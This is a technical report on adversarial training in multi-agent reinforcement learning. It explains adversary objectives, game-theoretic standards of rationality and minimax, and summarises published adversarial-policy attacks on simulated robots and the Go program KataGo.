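# Adversarial training against best-response adversaries, and when the trained victim is rational

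## The training setup and the two objectives an adversary can have

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a policy robust. A policy gives the probability of taking each available action for each observation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Policies that score well with the opponents or partners they trained with often fail with unfamiliar ones. In adversarial training, a designer therefore trains a second policy, the adversary, to expose the first policy's weaknesses, and then trains the first policy, the victim, to remove them.

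Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it and training on such altered pictures is a common defence. In early versions for simulated robots, the adversary pushed on the robot's body or varied the friction. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, instead studied an adversary that is another player in the victim's environment, with its own body and actions.

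Unlike friction, another player normally has a reward of its own. A designer can train the adversary to maximize that reward, or to minimize the victim's reward regardless of the effect on its own. These two objectives are equivalent in chess because it is zero-sum, but they differ in driving, trading or cooking together. In those settings, training against each one produces a different victim.

### Games, policies and best responses

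Two players are enough for the theory: a victim with policy π_v and an adversary with policy π_a. U_v(π_v, π_a) is the victim's expected reward when the two policies play each other, and U_a(π_v, π_a) is the adversary's. Each player's co-policy is the other player's policy. In a game with many steps, U_v and U_a are expected sums of the rewards at each step, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. In a matrix game, each player acts once, without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists the rewards. Matrix games are small enough to solve by hand, and the main difficulties of adversarial training appear in them.

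In a matrix game, a pure policy always takes the same action. A mixed policy randomises over actions, and its expected reward is the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards.

Games fall into types according to how the two rewards relate:

- In a zero-sum game the rewards always cancel. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails; the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.
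- In a common-payoff game the rewards are always equal. Two people who each choose a side of the road to drive on both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise.
- A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards, so the first two types are special cases of it. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each would rather the other swerved, and both do terribly if neither does.

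The running example is a common-payoff game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show how adversarial training can fail between partners. The victim chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

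Row A matches column C, and row B matches column D. Column E hurts both players whatever the victim does. If the victim plays A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected payoff is p for column C, 1 − p for column D, and −1 for column E.

A best response is a policy that maximises a player's own expected reward against a given co-policy. The adversary's best response is C if the victim plays A, and D if the victim plays B. Best responses need not be unique, and when two actions are both best, so is every mixture of them (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009, *Multiagent Systems*). If the victim plays A and B with probability 1/2 each, then C, D and every mixture of them give the adversary an expected reward of 1/2, and all are best responses.

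A policy is strictly dominated if a single alternative, possibly mixed, does better against every co-policy, and weakly dominated if such an alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. In the running game, C strictly dominates E because C's reward is never below 0 and E's is always −1. E is therefore never a best response, and an adversary maximizing its own reward would have no reason to play it.

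A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The running game has three equilibria. In two of them, the players coordinate on A and C or on B and D, and get 1. In the third, the victim plays A and B with equal probability, the adversary does the same with C and D, and they get 1/2 on average. Matching pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. Equilibrium is a property of the pair of policies, and it is only one of several standards by which the victim's policy might be called rational.

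### The training loop

In the basic procedure, the designer freezes the victim, trains an adversary against it, updates the victim against that adversary, and repeats.

Freezing the victim's policy π_v makes the adversary's half of the loop an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the victim is then part of the adversary's environment. The adversary does not need access to the victim's internal workings. Gleave and colleagues gave it only the ability to play against the victim and trained it with a standard learning algorithm.

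Their experiments used pairs of simulated robots in contests such as a penalty shootout and You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims were strong policies that other researchers had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps by self-play, in which a policy learns against copies or past versions of the players in its own training run. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so its losses came from how it reacted to seeing the blocker.

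Gleave and colleagues then trained the victim further against the new blocker. This cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the victim lost its ability to play against a normal one. Training against a random mix of the two blockers worked better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. They then repeated the loop, training fresh adversaries against the repaired victims. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they did so by tripping the runner, whereas the first had won without needing to touch it. Gleave and colleagues took this change in method as a sign that the first repair had removed a real weakness and that more rounds might remove others.

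An adversary trained this way only approximates the theoretical one. If it beats the victim, that proves the victim has a weakness at least as large as the one it exploited, but if it fails, that could mean either that the victim is robust or that the search missed something. Designers also vary the training schedule. Lauffer and colleagues describe a version in which the victim learns while the adversary attacks, rather than in a separate phase. Whatever the schedule, the designer still has to choose the adversary's objective.

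### Minimise the victim's reward, or maximise the adversary's own

Given a victim π_v, the two candidate objectives for the adversary are:

- choose π_a to minimise U_v(π_v, π_a);
- choose π_a to maximise U_a(π_v, π_a).

The first gives a minimising adversary and the second a best-response adversary. The victim's objective is the same in both cases: maximise U_v.

The literature contains both definitions, sometimes under the same name. Gleave and colleagues formally have the adversary maximise the discounted sum of its own rewards. Lauffer and colleagues cite them for adversarial training, but define it with an adversary that minimises U_v. The citation is understandable because Gleave and colleagues deliberately kept to zero-sum games, where U_a = −U_v and maximising one utility minimises the other. They did so on the ground that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative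 games such as driving. The two definitions differ only when someone applies the method to other games, as Lauffer and colleagues do.

A version of chicken from the same paper shows them coming apart. In each cell the victim's reward comes first.

| | Adversary swerves | Adversary drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Victim drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the victim swerves, both kinds of adversary drive on, because this gives the adversary 1 instead of 0 and the victim −1 instead of 0. If the victim drives on, a best-response adversary swerves and loses 1 rather than 10. A minimising adversary drives on and loses 10, because its objective does not include its own payoff. The next table compares this game with the others.

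| Victim's policy | Best-response adversary | Minimising adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies: heads | tails; victim gets −1 | tails; victim gets −1 |
| Chicken: swerve | drives on; victim gets −1 | drives on; victim gets −1 |
| Chicken: drive on | swerves; victim gets 1 | drives on; victim gets −10 |
| Running game: A | C; victim gets 1 | E; victim gets −1 |
| Running game: B | D; victim gets 1 | E; victim gets −1 |

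In the running game, the two adversaries always play different columns. The best-response adversary plays the column that suits the victim best, while the minimising adversary plays the one column against which nothing the victim does can improve its payoff.

In this report, a best-response adversary is one that maximises its own reward in the original game. The term is otherwise ambiguous, because a minimising adversary also best-responds in a sense, but in a different game where the designer has replaced the adversary's reward with −U_v.

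Even then, the best response may not be unique. In chicken, suppose the victim swerves with probability 0.9. Swerving and driving on both give the adversary an expected payoff of −0.1, so both are best responses. The victim's expected payoff is 0.1 if the adversary swerves and −1.9 if it drives on. A designer who trains against "the" best response has to choose which of these the victim will face, or accept whichever one the learning algorithm happens to find. Ties cannot matter in this way for an adversary that minimises U_v, since all its optimal policies leave the victim with the same U_v.

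### Two ways of updating the victim

The victim's objective is also ambiguous. "Maximise U_v" might mean maximising it against the current adversary, or against the adversary after it has had time to respond.

In the first kind of update the designer treats π_a as a constant and moves π_v in whatever direction raises U_v(π_v, π_a). This is what ordinary reinforcement learning does, and it is how Gleave and colleagues repaired their runner. In the second kind, the designer writes r(π_v) for the adversary's response to each possible victim policy and maximises

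F(π_v) = U_v(π_v, r(π_v)).

If the response changes smoothly, the slope of F has two parts:

dF/dπ_v = ∂U_v/∂π_v + (∂U_v/∂π_a) · (dr/dπ_v).

The first term is the ordinary update. The second measures how a change in the victim's policy changes the adversary's policy, and how that in turn affects the victim's reward. Methods that differentiate through another player's learning in this way are called opponent shaping. Lauffer and colleagues build their algorithm on one of these methods, but they use it to train the adversary, while the victim keeps the ordinary update.

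Large updates against a fixed adversary can make training cycle, as in matching pennies. Suppose the victim wins when the coins match and starts by showing heads. The adversary learns to show tails, the victim switches to tails, the adversary switches to heads, and so on forever. Lauffer and colleagues saw similar cycling when they ran adversarial training on rock-paper-scissors. An update that anticipates the adversary's response avoids the cycle. If the victim shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff against the adversary's best response is −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 1/2.

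When the adversary minimises U_v, small steps bring the two updates closer together. Suppose the designer retrains the adversary to its optimum after each small step by the victim. Wherever that optimum is unique, the second term in the slope is zero, because the adversary's response either does not change or shifts slightly around a point where U_v is at its minimum and so is flat to first order. The ordinary update then follows the slope of the victim's worst-case reward without explicitly anticipating the adversary's response. It may still jitter around a point such as p = 1/2, where the adversary's response jumps from one coin face to the other.

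This shortcut doesn't work for a best-response adversary, because its policy is optimal for U_a, and a shift in that policy can change U_v a great deal. In chicken, if training starts with a victim that swerves and an adversary that drives on, neither has a reason to change. The victim prefers −1 to −10 while the adversary is fixed, so training stops there with the victim getting −1. A designer who anticipates the adversary's responses would instead compare the rewards the victim gets after the adversary has responded to each policy. The adversary drives on if the victim swerves and swerves if the victim drives on, so the victim should drive on and get 1. Game theorists call a player who fixes a policy first, knowing that the other will see it and best-respond, a Stackelberg leader. The victim can count on the reward of 1 only if the other driver does see its policy and best-respond. Otherwise,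 driving on can get the victim −10.

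## What it can mean for the victim to be rational

Whether driving on in chicken is rational depends on what the other driver will do. Game theorists have several standards of rationality, which differ mainly in what they let a player assume about the other. From weakest to strongest, a victim's policy can be:

- undominated: no single alternative does better against every co-policy;
- a best response to some co-policy, however implausible that co-policy is;
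- rationalizable: a best response to a belief about an adversary that itself best-responds to such a belief, and so on without end;
- a best response to the adversary it actually faces (when this holds for both players, their policies form a Nash equilibrium);
- a best response in every situation the game allows, including situations that play never reaches.

The victim is rational in this sense if its policy would be optimal under some belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over the adversary's policies. The trained network need not hold any beliefs.

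### Undominated policies and best responses

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so a victim that cooperates fails even the weakest standard of rationality.

That argument assumes that the adversary's choice does not depend on the victim's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that cooperating may be rational for a player who believes that the other player can see and will match its choice. The assumption matters in adversarial training because, if a designer retrains the adversary after every change to the victim, the adversary does depend on the victim's policy, even if it has no reason to match it.

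A policy can be dominated by a mixture of other policies even if no single policy dominates it. In the next game, the victim can bet on the adversary's column or abstain. The table shows the victim's rewards.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on L** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bet on R** | 0 | 3 |
| **Abstain** | 1 | 1 |

Neither bet dominates abstaining, since each bet gets 0 in one column. But choosing between the bets by coin toss gives an expected payoff of 1.5 in both columns, so it strictly dominates abstaining. Abstaining is also never a best response. If the adversary plays L with probability q, the bets have expected payoffs of 3q and 3(1 − q), and the larger of these is always at least 1.5. If the payoff for abstaining were 2 instead of 1, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be the best response to q = 1/2.

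David Pearce proved in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) that, in a finite two-player game, a policy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any co-policy. It is easy to show that a strictly dominated policy s is never a best response, since a policy that does better than s in every column also does better against every weighted average of columns.

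For the other direction, suppose that s is never a best response. Then every co-policy q has some policy m that improves on s, but a different q might call for a different m, and dominance requires a single m that works against all of them. Write the improvement as

g(m, q) = U_v(m, q) − U_v(s, q)

and imagine a zero-sum game in which the victim chooses m to maximise g and an opponent chooses q to minimise it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference to the value of such a game which player has to commit first:

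min over q of max over m of g(m, q) = max over m of min over q of g(m, q).

The left side is positive because the victim can improve on s whatever q is. The right side is therefore positive too, so a single m improves on s against every q and thus strictly dominates s.

*Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) shows that, in two-player games, the number of adversary actions also limits how many of the victim's actions a dominating mixture needs to include. If the adversary has two actions, a mixture of two of the victim's actions is enough, as in the betting game.

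Lauffer and colleagues define a policy as rational if it is a best response to at least one possible co-policy. They require this of the adversary and note that the requirement changes nothing for the victim, which they already train to maximise its own reward.

With three or more players, the equivalence needs an extra condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Charles bets on what Ann and Bob will do. One bet pays him 3 if Ann plays up, and another pays 3 if she plays down. A third pays 2 if Ann plays up and Bob plays left, or if Ann plays down and Bob plays right. Nothing strictly dominates the third bet. If Ann and Bob coordinate by a shared coin toss, it is worth 2, while the others are worth 1.5 on average. If they choose independently, the third bet is never the best. A victim facing two adversaries can therefore be undominated but a best response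 only to adversaries that coordinate.

### When the victim cannot mix its policies

The proof assumes that the victim can mix any two policies, which a victim in deep reinforcement learning may not be able to do. For example, Lauffer and colleagues work with policies that have no memory of earlier steps. Such a policy can randomise at every step, but it cannot pick one of two policies at random at the start of an episode and follow it throughout.

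Suppose placing a bet in the game above takes two identical moves, and the victim gets the same observation both times. Two moves to the left earn 3 if the adversary plays L, and two moves to the right earn 3 if it plays R. Abstaining at the first step ends the game with a reward of 1, and any other sequence earns 0. A victim with memory can toss a coin once, repeat the chosen move, and expect 1.5 whether the adversary plays L or R. A memoryless victim has to toss again at the second step, so its moves differ half the time and it expects only 0.75.

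No memoryless policy gets more than 1 in both columns, so none of them dominates abstaining. But abstaining is never a best response, because either always moving left or always moving right earns at least 1.5 against any given co-policy. Abstaining therefore meets only one of the two weakest standards, since it is undominated but irrational by the definition of Lauffer and colleagues.

The same gap affects beliefs about the adversary. In a matrix game, being unsure whether the adversary will play L or R is equivalent to facing one that randomises between them. But in a game with several steps, if the adversary has no memory, uncertainty between two of its policies may not correspond to any single policy it could play. The victim's policy can then be optimal given that uncertainty without being a best response to any one adversary policy.

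Infinitely many actions, such as every possible torque on a robot's joint, are less of an obstacle. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends Pearce's result from finite to compact strategy sets, which include any closed and bounded range of numbers. Memory also helps, because a player who remembers its own past moves and observations can reproduce any mixture of whole policies by randomising at each step. Lauffer and colleagues note that their methods work for policies with memory too.

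### Rationalizability

A best response to some co-policy can still be a poor choice if the adversary has no reason to play that co-policy. In this game, the victim's reward comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the adversary plays L with probability q, then T is worth 3q to the victim and B is worth 1, so T is a best response whenever q is at least 1/3. But the adversary gets 0 from L and 1 from R whatever the victim does, so an adversary that maximizes its own reward would never play L. Against R, the victim should play B. T is still rational by the definition of Lauffer and colleagues, which requires only that it be a best response to some co-policy and places no condition on that co-policy.

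Rationalizability adds that condition. Pearce (1984) and Bernheim (1984) proposed it independently, the latter in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*. Bernheim assumes that each player maximises expected reward given some belief about the other's choice, and that both players know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. The victim may then choose T only if it can explain why the adversary would play L, which requires a belief that makes L optimal for the adversary. No such belief exists, so T is not rationalizable.

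The chain of explanations can be circular. In matching pennies, where the victim wins if the coins match, the victim can show heads because it expects the adversary to show heads. The adversary might show heads because it expects the victim to show tails. The victim might show tails because it expects the adversary to show tails, and the adversary might show tails because it expects the victim to show heads, which is the choice the chain started from. Each choice is a best response to the next, so heads and tails are rationalizable for both players.

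In a finite two-player game, a simple procedure finds all the rationalizable actions:

1. Remove every action that is strictly dominated, for both players.
2. In the smaller game, remove every action that has now become strictly dominated.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

This is iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. In the T/B game, the first round removes L. With L gone, T earns 0 and B earns 1, so the second round removes T and leaves B and R. Rational players who share a common belief in each other's rationality choose only actions that survive elimination, and they could choose any action that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory.

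Elimination often leaves many strategies. In the running game it removes E but leaves A and B, and in chicken it removes nothing. Bernheim calls the large number of rationalizable strategies a severe problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour.

The procedure also needs more information than the weaker standards do. The victim's rewards are enough to check whether T is a best response to some co-policy, but checking whether T is rationalizable also requires the adversary's rewards, and a mistake about those can reverse the answer. If the adversary in fact gets 2 from L, elimination removes R first and then B, leaving T as the victim's only rationalizable action.

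### The adversary the victim actually faces

Two players can each have a coherent justification for their choice and still fail to coordinate. Bernheim takes an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. Suppose these are the only two options, and each person gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. A native who waits at Grand Central is best-responding to the belief that the other person will go there, and the other person would go there if they expected the native to. The same reasoning applies to a tourist who waits at the Empire State Building. When a native and a tourist try to meet this way, both choices are rationalizable, but neither is a best response to the other, and both people get 0.

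Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring both players' beliefs to be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players are in equilibrium if both are rational and each knows what the other will do. Every policy in an equilibrium is also rationalizable, because each player can justify its own policy by the other's and the other's by its own. Bernheim argues that rationality does not require correct beliefs. A player who chooses without seeing the other's choice can only optimise against what it expects, and that expectation may be reasonable but wrong.

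Bernheim analyses a process in which each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the other's last choice, an idealised version of adversarial training with a best-response adversary. He proves that when both players have finitely many strategies, they play only rationalizable ones after some number of rounds. This guarantee does not extend to Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the players cycle endlessly between heads and tails, which are both rationalizable, without ever reaching an equilibrium.

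Equilibrium is a stronger standard than rationalizability only when both players best-respond. If the adversary in the T/B game plays L, perhaps because its training went wrong, then T is the victim's best response even though T is not rationalizable. A designer who checks only that the victim best-responds to its training adversary could therefore end up with a victim suited to an opponent that plays as no self-interested player would.

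### Situations that play never reaches

An equilibrium can depend on behaviour that never happens. Suppose a victim robot is crossing a corridor and an adversary robot chooses whether to enter from the other end. If the adversary stays out, the victim gets 2 and the adversary gets 0. If the adversary enters, the victim can either back up, in which case each robot gets 1, or block the way, in which case each gets −1.

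A victim that would block and an adversary that stays out are in Nash equilibrium, because the adversary prefers 0 to −1 and the victim gets the highest reward in the game. But if the adversary did enter, blocking would earn the victim −1 and backing up would earn it 1, so blocking fails the strongest of the five standards. When both players meet that standard in a game where all moves are visible, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' policies are best responses to each other from every point onwards. Game theorists find it by working backwards from the end of the game. Here the victim would back up, so the adversary enters, and both get 1.

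The victim earns less this way than in the equilibrium where it blocks. As in the game of chicken, it would gain by making a visible commitment, in this case to blocking. A victim that is rational at every step can therefore do worse than one that has committed to an action in advance.

Blocking is also weakly dominated, since it does as well as backing up if the adversary stays out and worse if the adversary enters. But it is rationalizable, because blocking is a best response to an adversary that stays out, and staying out is a best response to a victim that blocks. Asheim and Dufwenberg note that rationalizability in general allows weakly dominated policies. Bernheim sees nothing strictly irrational in them, because a player who is certain that the other will not enter loses nothing by planning to block. He finds that certainty implausible, however, and proposes a refinement in which every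 action has at least a tiny probability. Blocking is then no longer optimal, because the adversary sometimes enters by mistake.

Situations that the victim never reaches during training are a practical problem in reinforcement learning, because it gets no reward data from them. Its behaviour there depends on how its network was initialised and how it generalises from other situations. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the runner that fell over when the blocker lay on the ground had probably met few such blockers in self-play.

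Theorists disagree about what a rational player should expect after an opponent makes a move that no rational player would make. The victim could assume that the adversary will play rationally from then on, which fits subgame perfection. Or it could take the move as evidence about how the adversary will behave later, which can justify different responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first assumption as acceptable after one deviation from rational play but less intuitive when deviations are frequent or systematic. An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward may deviate systematically.

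If a player remembers its past moves, a plan that is optimal at the outset remains optimal at each decision it leads to. Without memory, this can fail, as in the absent-minded driver, a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver gets 0 for leaving the motorway at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If he must choose between always exiting and never exiting, the better plan is never to exit, which earns 1. Yet when he reaches an exit and thinks it equally likely to be either one, leaving seems to be worth 2. Similarly, the policy that looks best to a memoryless victim before an episode can differ from the one that looks best during it.

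### Security as a separate standard

All five standards concern what is best given some co-policy or belief. A security policy instead maximises the reward the victim is guaranteed whatever the adversary does. In matching pennies, always showing heads is a best response to an adversary that tosses its coin, but it guarantees only −1. Tossing the coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.

A security policy is never strictly dominated, since a policy that did better against every co-policy would also have a better worst case. By Pearce's result, in a finite two-player game it is therefore a best response to some co-policy. But it need not be rationalizable. For example, if we swap the victim's two rewards in row T of the T/B game, T earns 0 against L and 3 against R, and the security policy becomes B, which guarantees 1. A self-interested adversary still always plays R, so the victim earns 2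 less than it could because it is guarding against L, which the adversary has no reason to play.

In return, the victim does not need to know the adversary's rewards, or which of several equilibria the adversary is following. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that players who take their policies from different equilibria can both get less than they could have guaranteed themselves. In chicken, there are two equilibria in which one driver drives on and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. If both follow the equilibrium they prefer, both drive on and get −10, while swerving would have guaranteed each of them at least −1.

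The guaranteed reward is also only a lower bound on what a security policy earns in practice. A Nash equilibrium gives every player at least its guaranteed reward, which is a common argument for equilibrium. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven find two-player games in which both players earn more when both use security policies than they would in any Nash equilibrium. This advantage can survive small changes to the rewards, but only if both players have at least two actions and one has at least three.

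## Zero-sum games, where the two objectives coincide, and how far beyond them this extends

In a zero-sum game, U_a = −U_v. For any fixed victim, the adversary policy that makes U_a as large as possible therefore makes U_v as small as possible:

argmax over π_a of U_a(π_v, π_a) = argmin over π_a of U_v(π_v, π_a).

In a zero-sum game, the best-response adversary and the minimising adversary are the same, so the designer does not have to choose between them, and ties between best responses do no harm. Preparing for the worst case is not overcautious, because an adversary pursuing its own interest will try to bring that case about. All of this also holds when the rewards sum to some other constant, as in chess with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, because adding a constant to a reward does not change which policy maximises it.

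### Three values that agree

Three numbers describe how well the victim can do in a game:

- the security value, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the adversary does;
- the Nash payoff, which is what it gets in equilibrium;
- the commitment value, which is what it can get by fixing its policy first, when the adversary sees that policy and best-responds.

Émile Borel and John von Neumann used the security value when they first formalised zero-sum games in the 1920s. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) point out that this approach combined three points of view, one for each number, that can disagree in other games.

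In a zero-sum game, an adversary that best-responds to a committed victim also minimises the victim's reward. The victim should therefore commit to the policy with the highest worst-case reward, so its commitment value equals its security value.

The Nash payoff takes more work. It depends on the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and which holds when both players have finitely many actions and can mix them freely:

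max over π_v of min over π_a of U_v(π_v, π_a) = min over π_a of max over π_v of U_v(π_v, π_a).

On the left side, the victim commits first and the adversary responds; on the right, the order is reversed. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because knowing the adversary's policy can only help the victim. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal, so the victim does no worse by committing first. We call their common value v.

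Suppose the victim plays a security policy, which guarantees it at least v, and the adversary plays a policy that holds the victim to at most v. The victim then gets exactly v. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, also proves the converse. Suppose the victim gets x in some equilibrium. The adversary is best-responding, so x is the worst reward the victim's policy can get. If another policy had a worst case better than x, it would earn more than x against the current adversary, and the victim would gain by switching to it, which is impossible in equilibrium. The victim's policy is therefore a security policy, and x = v.

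In the betting game from the previous section, the three values agree if the adversary loses whatever the victim wins. The victim can guarantee itself 1.5 by tossing a coin between the bets, and the adversary can prevent it from getting more by tossing a coin between the columns. So the victim gets 1.5 whether it commits first, commits second or moves at the same time as the adversary.

Because the security policies and the equilibrium policies are the same, two players who pick from different equilibria are still in equilibrium with each other, unlike the two drivers in chicken who both drive on. Schmid also notes that a player who uses security policies and takes both roles equally often, such as white and black in chess, cannot lose on average. But a security policy may fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, a victim that tosses its coin averages 0 even against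 an opponent that always shows heads.

A security policy in a zero-sum game thus meets every standard of rationality from the previous section except perhaps the strictest, which requires optimal play in every situation. Schmid gives a game in which a policy guarantees the value of 1 but plays badly in one branch. If an adversary enters such a branch, the victim may miss a chance to earn more than v, but it still gets at least v.

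The minimax theorem can fail when the victim cannot mix its policies. In the two-move version of the betting game, a memoryless victim that commits first can guarantee itself only 1, but an adversary that commits first cannot hold the victim below 1.5. The game also has no equilibrium in memoryless policies, because the victim's best response is always to move consistently left or right, and the adversary then prefers the other column. The two adversaries still coincide in this game, but the victim trained against them cannot reach the value it would have if the theorem held.

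### Cycling, and what averaging repairs

Schmid shows that if players keep best-responding to each other's last policy and their policies stop changing, those policies are in equilibrium. But the policies may cycle instead, as in matching pennies. In rock-paper-scissors, the victim goes from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock. Each version of the victim beats the adversary it trained against and loses every game to the next adversary. Schmid gives an example of the same problem in a game where all moves are visible. It occurs because one player's best responses include bad moves in branches that are not currently reached.

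In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the designer could keep the three versions of the victim and pick one at random before each game. Against any adversary, this mixture averages 0 points, which is the security value. But averaging over a cycle does not always work. Suppose a win with rock earns 2 points instead of 1, and the loser's score falls by 2. The best responses are the same, so training goes through the same cycle, and the average policy still plays each action a third of the time. An adversary that always plays rock beats this policy by an average of 1/3 point per game. The security policy plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

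Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, fixes this by having each player best-respond to the average of all the opponent's past policies instead of the last one. If the victim has played too little paper, rock remains the adversary's best response for longer, which gives the victim more reason to play paper. The latest responses may keep switching between actions, but in a finite two-player zero-sum game the averages approach an equilibrium. The designer should therefore deploy the average policy rather than the last one.

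In games with several steps, the designer has to average whole policies rather than the probabilities at each step. Suppose a victim reaches some position only if it continues at two successive steps. One version continues with probability 0.8 at each step and reaches the position 64% of the time, while another continues with probability 0.2 and reaches it 4% of the time. Picking one of the two versions at random before the game reaches the position 34% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5 at each step, so the resulting policy reaches the position only 25% of the time and behaves differently from the mixture.

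The convergence result also assumes that each player finds a best response. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out that deep reinforcement learning may not find one, either because it gets stuck at a policy that no small change improves or because the network cannot represent the optimal policy.

### Strong victims that remain exploitable

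A policy's exploitability is the difference between v and its worst-case reward. Measuring it exactly requires a best response, which takes too much computation to find in large games, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability.

The robot experiments by Gleave and colleagues show that a victim can be highly exploitable even when the training objective is right. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker that lay on the ground won far more often than a normal one, and it trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as the victim. If the victim and its self-play opponent had been in equilibrium, no adversary could have done better than that opponent.

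Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain why the victims lost. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and sumo wrestling, but between 30% and 50% of the time in the penalty shootout. In sumo between humanoid robots, an adversary loses if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying on the ground. One victim fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did.

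The attack also worked less well on four-legged robots than on humanoids. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because 15 numbers describe the four-legged adversary's joint positions, compared with 24 for the humanoid's, which leaves the adversary fewer ways to influence what the victim observes. Hiding the blocker's position from the runner protected it from the adversary but raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, so the runner had been using that information to its advantage against normal opponents.

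Retraining the victim protected it against the first adversary but not the next. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victim had seen too few kinds of opponent and had moved from one local equilibrium to another. At a local equilibrium, neither player can improve by changing its policy slightly, though a larger change might help. They therefore trained a victim against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between updating the opponents against a fixed victim and updating the victim against all of them. Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the victim, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times the victim's timesteps in total.

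The experiments used two small zero-sum games. In one, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps lost to new adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. When victims trained against 80 opponents instead, an adversary needed almost twice as long to get ahead, but adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. Adversaries attacking the self-play victims got worse with further training, so the comparison depends partly on when the attacker stops training.

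In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to infer it. The attack failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless symbols. An optimal player would ignore the channel, but with 50 possible symbols, adversaries learned to use it to confuse their victims. Two opponents were enough to make the victim much more robust, and adding more made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows, and Laser Tag allows more than Simple Push.

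### Attacks on Go programs, and attempts to stop them

The robot policies were not especially good players, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. To test this, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits to positions in the search tree. There was reason to expect KataGo to be robust, because Go is zero-sum, idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium, and self-play should already have found any weakness that was easy to discover.

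Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network they could query but not inspect. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy, a newly trained adversary got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

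If KataGo played a security policy, it would win at least half its games on average when playing both colours equally often. It won far fewer against the adversaries. The adversaries were poor Go players that human amateurs could beat, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Exploitability is therefore a poor measure of a program's strength against ordinary opponents. As Schmid observes, a strong chess player that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a player that always resigns.

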